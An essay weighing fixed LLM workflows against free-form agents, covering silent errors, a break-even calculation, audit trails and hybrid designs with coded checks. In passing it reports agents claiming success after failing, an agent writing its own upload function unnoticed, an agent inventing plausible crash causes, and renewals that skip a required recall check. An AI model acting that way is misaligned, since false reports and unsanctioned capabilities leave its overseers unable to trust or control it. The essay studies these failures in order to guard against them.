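Developers often choose a fixed workflow because they know in advance which steps it will take. The record of rigid automation suggests an argument against treating this as a sign of reliability:

1. Software whose order of steps people wrote in advance fails on many inputs they did not provide for, often without an error that anyone notices.
2. A fixed workflow keeps such an order of steps, even though a language model carries out some of them.
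3. A fixed workflow's predictability therefore makes it look more reliable than it is.

This conclusion does not imply that agents are more reliable. A workflow that fails on every unanticipated input can still be excellent if such inputs occur in only one case in a million.

### Who argues for fixed paths and who for agents

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a category error to let a language model decide when to repeat a step or stop, because the model samples each decision from a probability distribution. If a model chooses the right next step 99 percent of the time, the chance of 50 right choices in a row is only about 61 percent (0.99⁵⁰). A loop in ordinary code runs the required number of times. The calculation slightly understates agents' reliability, because they can notice a wrong step and correct it.

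*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach at the Chinese company Alibaba. Experts write the procedure as code, and the model handles limited tasks inside it, such as interpreting an error log. Both groups make an exception for open-ended work. Qi and colleagues leave exploratory research to agents. Qiu's group found that a fixed procedure helped less with simulated science experiments that required discovery.

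Many companies have made the same choice. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose systems were in use or in pilot tests, and 16 of them had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. In a wider survey, 68 percent of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams gave up some capability to keep control. Pan and colleagues call all these systems agents, but many would count as fixed workflows here.

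On the other side, Zunic argues in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* that every hand-written layer around a model locks in its author's assumptions about what the model needs. Zunic co-founded Browser Use, whose software lets agents operate web browsers, and recommends giving the model as much freedom as possible and adding restrictions where tests show a need. A follow-up, *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, describes an agent that had to upload a file, found no function for it, and wrote one. The company found out later, when someone read the code changes. Zunic gives no success rates, and the missing function in this example was easier to notice than a wrong number that looks normal.

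Strands Agents' *What We Learned from One Year of Building Production Agents* makes a related point about upkeep. Strands is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) toolkit for building agents. Its developers saw customers split a simple report on system alarms among three agents in a fixed order, and a better model made that structure unnecessary a few months later. Anthropic has also moved partway toward less fixed structure, and now advises trying a single agent before a workflow.

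*Building an internal agent* describes an intermediate approach at the company Imprint. A model was supposed to mark messages in a chat channel once the proposed code changes they linked to were finished. It sometimes marked messages whose changes were unfinished, and colleagues then ignored changes that still needed a review. Imprint put a script in control instead. The company still starts every new process with the model in control and moves to code only where the model is too unreliable or too slow.

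### Language models read inputs that older programs could not

Much of the brittleness of older automation came from how it read its inputs. A program misread a German amount, a bot could not find a renamed button, and a template returned the tax instead of the total. Language models can handle many such changes, so an input that an older program was not built to handle may be ordinary for a fixed workflow that uses one.

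*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of extracting key fields, such as the invoice number and total, from 5,680 invoices. Hand-written text patterns got 20.3 percent of the fields right. A fixed sequence of steps that called Claude Opus 4.5 to read each field got 80.0 percent right. A single direct request to the model did equally well, so fixing the order of steps did not reduce accuracy on these fields.

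This is a strong objection to applying old failure rates to new workflows, but many failures in the record did not come from misreading the input. MYCIN recorded the cholera bacterium correctly, and Robodebt used correct annual earnings. The Medicaid systems that checked whole households would have made the same mistake with perfect data. In each case the fault lay in a rule or a missing branch, and people still write the rules and branches of a fixed workflow.

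A model that reads inputs more accurately can also make the remaining errors harder to notice, since it may return a plausible value where a text pattern would return a blank.

### Successes go unreported

Most of the well-known cases are well known because something went wrong. A payroll program that pays everyone correctly doesn't lead to an inquiry, so these cases can't show how often rigid automation fails.

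This objection doesn't affect the first premise, which concerns what happens once an unanticipated input arrives. The word "often" in "often without an error" is easier to challenge. Nearly all the broken page locators that Stocco and colleagues counted found nothing, which usually stops a script visibly. But silent failures that nobody has discovered are also missing from the record. The hospital in Boston discovered only by chance that its thyroid reminders were missing.

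Reports of success are also biased. Pan and colleagues studied systems that had already reached users or pilot tests. They found some of these through their own professional contacts, and they warn that company policies affected who took part. Three-quarters of the teams they interviewed had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, comparisons between versions, and monitoring, which may all miss an error that looks normal. The teams' preference for workflows is good evidence that workflows are easier to control, but weak evidence about how often the results are right.

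### Agents fail silently too

According to *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), an agent can misunderstand the goal, plan too few steps or pick the wrong tool. It may still report success. The weaknesses of fixed workflows therefore matter to the choice between workflows and agents only in comparison with the weaknesses of agents.

The most direct comparison comes from *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*, in which Liguori, an engineer at AWS, built several versions of an assistant that renews library books. The assistant had to check that a book was not recalled, use the customer's real card number, limit renewals to 30 days, send a confirmation and stay friendly. Each version went through six scenarios 100 times. Five involved a renewal, and in the sixth the customer only asked which books were checked out.

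| Scenarios | Fixed workflow | Agent with short instructions | Agent with coded checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five renewal scenarios | 96.6% | 79.0% | 100% |
| Question about checked-out books | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| All six | 80.8% | 82.5% | 100% |

The workflow only had steps for renewals, so it failed on nearly every question. The agent with short instructions answered every question but was less reliable at renewals, the main job. In 43 percent of its failed runs, it renewed a book without checking for a recall, and the customer would have seen an ordinary renewal. An agent with a long written procedure passed 99.8 percent of all runs, so agents don't have to do worse on anticipated cases.

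Liguori was testing AWS's own product and knew about the question in advance. A first step that sorted requests would have prevented the workflow's failure. But Liguori points out that a customer may also write "What books do I have? Renew all of them", and each such combination makes the workflow more complicated.

Qiu and colleagues found the opposite weakness in agents on a travel-planning test with 1,000 tasks. An agent told not to repeat restaurants still repeated them 156 times. A fixed workflow removed each used restaurant from the list and repeated none. It also completed 35.56 percent of plans without breaking any rule, compared with 18 percent for the best rival, although both used Claude Sonnet 4. But Qiu and colleagues had focused their code on unstated common-sense rules, and the workflow broke the customer's explicit requirements, such as a budget, 336 times, compared with 265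 for the rival.

In Qi and colleagues' test of computer use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 86.8 percent of tasks in three areas when a program controlled the loop. The model scored 72.1 percent when it ran its own loop, but that score comes from a public leaderboard, so other differences in the setup may have contributed to the gap. The program let the model's judgements determine which functions ran next, so this result supports coded loops and stopping rules more than a completely fixed sequence.

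### Predictability limits actions and helps auditors

Some organisations want predictability for reasons other than accuracy. At Alibaba, engineers diagnose a server that has run out of memory by copying its memory to a file, which briefly freezes the program. Customers notice the delay if the server is still handling their requests. This happened about six times a quarter before Qiu and colleagues' workflow blocked the copy until the server was out of service, and it has not happened since.

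A limit like this works even when nobody foresaw the cause of the memory problem, so the argument from unanticipated inputs barely applies to it. But it does not require a fixed order of steps. The tool that copies the memory could check the same condition and reject the call if an agent made it too early. The need to limit actions is therefore a reason to write limits in code, but only a weak reason to write the whole sequence of steps in code.

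Fixed paths have a clearer advantage in audits. Trooskens and colleagues emphasise that an auditor can trace each decision in their system to a line of code. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, puts reproducibility at about 50 percent for an agent's run and 100 percent for a fully coded procedure. Traceability and reproducibility help an organisation find the cause of a disputed decision and correct every similar case.

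Somebody still has to dispute a wrong decision. Trooskens and colleagues give the example of an insurer deciding whether to cover a drug for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's notes and fills in four fields, and code then applies the insurer's rules. One field records whether earlier treatments have failed, and it allows only "yes" or "no", with no option for "not mentioned". If the notes omit this and the model answers "no", an obese patient without diabetes is refused the drug. The log records only the denial and the version of the rules, and an auditor who reruns the code gets the same refusal.

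### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a workflow returns a wrong result for 1 percent of anticipated inputs and 40 percent of unanticipated ones. An agent gets 3 percent and 15 percent wrong. These numbers are invented. If *u* is the share of inputs that are unanticipated, the error rates are:

workflow: 0.01(1 − *u*) + 0.40*u* = 0.01 + 0.39*u*

agent: 0.03(1 − *u*) + 0.15*u* = 0.03 + 0.12*u*

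They are equal when 0.27*u* = 0.02, so *u* is about 0.074. The agent makes fewer errors overall if more than about 7.4 percent of inputs are unanticipated.

Now suppose that all errors on anticipated inputs are silent. On unanticipated inputs, half the workflow's errors are silent, because it often stops, but nine-tenths of the agent's are. The silent error rates are:

workflow: 0.01(1 − *u*) + 0.20*u* = 0.01 + 0.19*u*

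agent: 0.03(1 − *u*) + 0.135*u* = 0.03 + 0.105*u*

These are equal when 0.085*u* = 0.02, so *u* is about 0.235, or 23.5 percent. Between the two break-even points, the agent makes fewer errors but more silent ones:

| Unanticipated share | Workflow errors per 10,000 (silent) | Agent errors per 10,000 (silent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 178 (138) | 324 (321) |
| 10% | 490 (290) | 420 (405) |
| 30% | 1,270 (670) | 660 (615) |

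A company that can estimate what its errors cost doesn't have to choose between the two counts. If a silent error costs €50 and a visible one costs €5 to sort out, the break-even is about 19.3 percent, excluding the cost of running either system.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the agent got only 2 percent of anticipated inputs wrong, it would make fewer errors overall than the workflow once unanticipated inputs reached about 3.8 percent of all inputs. If an "other" branch made nine-tenths of the workflow's errors on unanticipated inputs visible, the workflow would make fewer silent errors than the agent, whatever the share of unanticipated inputs. For a company mainly worried about silent errors, adding that branch may matter more than choosing between a workflow and an agent.

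The same algebra applies to Liguori's test if the question about checked-out books is treated as the unanticipated input. The workflow and the agent with short instructions perform equally well when such questions make up about 15 percent of requests. In the test they made up one request in six (16.7 percent), so the agent did slightly better. At 10 percent, the workflow would have led by 87.1 to 81.1 percent. The agent with coded checks would have performed best at any share.

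### Why the unanticipated share is hard to know

A developer can't list inputs nobody has thought of, and the people who design a workflow usually write its test cases too. Liguori makes the same point about instructions for agents, since live use always brings situations the tests did not include.

A running workflow's own statistics are a poor guide to unanticipated inputs, because the exception queue contains only those that failed a check.

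A better method is to have people read a random sample of real cases and mark those for which the workflow has no suitable branch. If a sample of 39 contains none, the company can be 95 percent confident that such cases make up less than 7.4 percent of the total. A company that has kept its old cases can do this before launch. To recognise that a case does not fit, the reviewers may need to know more about the subject than the workflow's developer does.

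Developers will then add branches for the cases they found, which leaves the kinds of case that nobody has seen yet. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea, gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. If reviewers sort 1,000 cases by kind and 12 kinds appear exactly once, that chance is about 12 in 1,000.

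Both estimates depend on future cases resembling past ones. A new supplier, a changed law or a redesigned website can suddenly raise the share of unanticipated inputs. The two error rates for these inputs are also hard to estimate, because a sample with few of them gives little evidence about how either system handles them.

### Designs that combine the two

A company can use a fixed workflow for ordinary cases and a more flexible method for the rest, or let an agent act freely within coded limits.

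#### A fixed path that hands over

Alibaba uses a workflow to turn crash reports from an Android app into repair tickets for its engineers. If the workflow can't match a crash to the company's own code, it passes the case to a person. An earlier free-form agent without this rule invented plausible causes. False tickets fell from roughly 30 percent to 8 percent. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to this rule and a second one that blocks a ticket when no code change is a likely cause. But people have to handle the cases that the workflow rejects.

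The workflow can also hand control to a model. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, infer from an agent's past runs which steps must come before others. A program then runs the steps in a valid order without a model and returns control to one if a fault occurs, such as a step lacking the information it needs.

Malik describes a system that resolves network incidents for Microsoft Azure. When a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, the code that read it failed, and the system switched to a version of the procedure in which a model read the output. It went back to code after a series of successful runs. But the system switched because the code failed visibly. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have read the wrong column without an error, and the model might never have taken over.

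#### An agent with coded checks

The library assistant that passed all 600 runs was an agent that chose its own steps. Before each renewal, ordinary code checked which tools the agent had already used. If the agent had not looked up the book's status, or had the wrong card number, the code blocked the renewal and sent the agent a message with the needed correction. A separate model checked the tone of the replies. The agent used about a third as much input text as the one with the long written procedure.

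These checks are hand-written, so they can be brittle too. The code that Liguori prints checks whether the agent has looked up a book, but not whether it is the book the agent is about to renew. If a customer asks to renew several books, looking up the first would satisfy the check for all of them. One recalled book would also stop the agent from renewing the others. None of the six scenarios involved more than one renewal, so the perfect score does not cover this case.

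Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *XFlow*, put the checks between several models that work together. Other models can rely on one model's output only after it passes checks on its format and source and, where the developer requires it, a person approves it. This could stop a malformed or unauthorised value from spreading, but a reviewer would still have to notice a wrong value that was plausible and in the right format.

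#### Code that a model writes once

A model can also write a program for the task, which then runs without the model. Trooskens and colleagues tested this on 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and filling in its inputs. Writing the code used 9,600 tokens, the units that measure a model's text, while asking the model directly used 552 each time. The code therefore used fewer tokens overall after about 17 uses.

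Each program had to pass checks for security, correct syntax, successful execution and correct answers. The first three checks would have accepted all 400 programs. The answer check rejected 16 that ran normally but gave wrong results, which would otherwise have become silent failures. This check relies on examples with known answers, so it can't reject a program for mishandling an input missing from those examples.

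*Agentic Compilation* (2026) applies the same idea to websites by having a model write the sequence of browser actions once. This avoids the cost of calling the model on every run, but it also means the model can't detect that a page has changed unless the system calls it again after a failure.

Malik's system at Azure replaces an agent with code in stages, as successful runs accumulate. At first, an agent investigates each new type of incident, and a person approves any change it proposes. After at least ten successful runs, most of them with the same sequence of actions, the system fixes the order of steps and uses a model only for interpretation. After at least 50 more successes and a human review of the logic, it can remove the model. Over eight months, fully coded procedures grew from none to about 45 percent of runs. The cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent while the number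 of incidents roughly doubled. These results come from one company, without a comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the saving.

Malik warns that the system may convert a procedure to code before it has seen enough variation. After 50 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That rate is close to the first break-even point in the invented example, and the calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure.

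#### Recorded runs with checks

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*, record a person or an agent completing a task and store the run at two levels of detail. The detailed version is a script of clicks and entries for a familiar page. The general version describes the task in words, and a model uses it when the script no longer fits. A check compares each action with the earlier runs before the action is taken.

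In Feng and colleagues' example of an online form, the check blocks the user from filling in the date after a certain other field because no recorded run had used that order. The form would have accepted the entry. Because the check treats anything unfamiliar as a possible error, it makes some silent failures visible but also stops harmless variations. Feng and colleagues report no success rates, so it is unclear how often the check would interrupt ordinary work.
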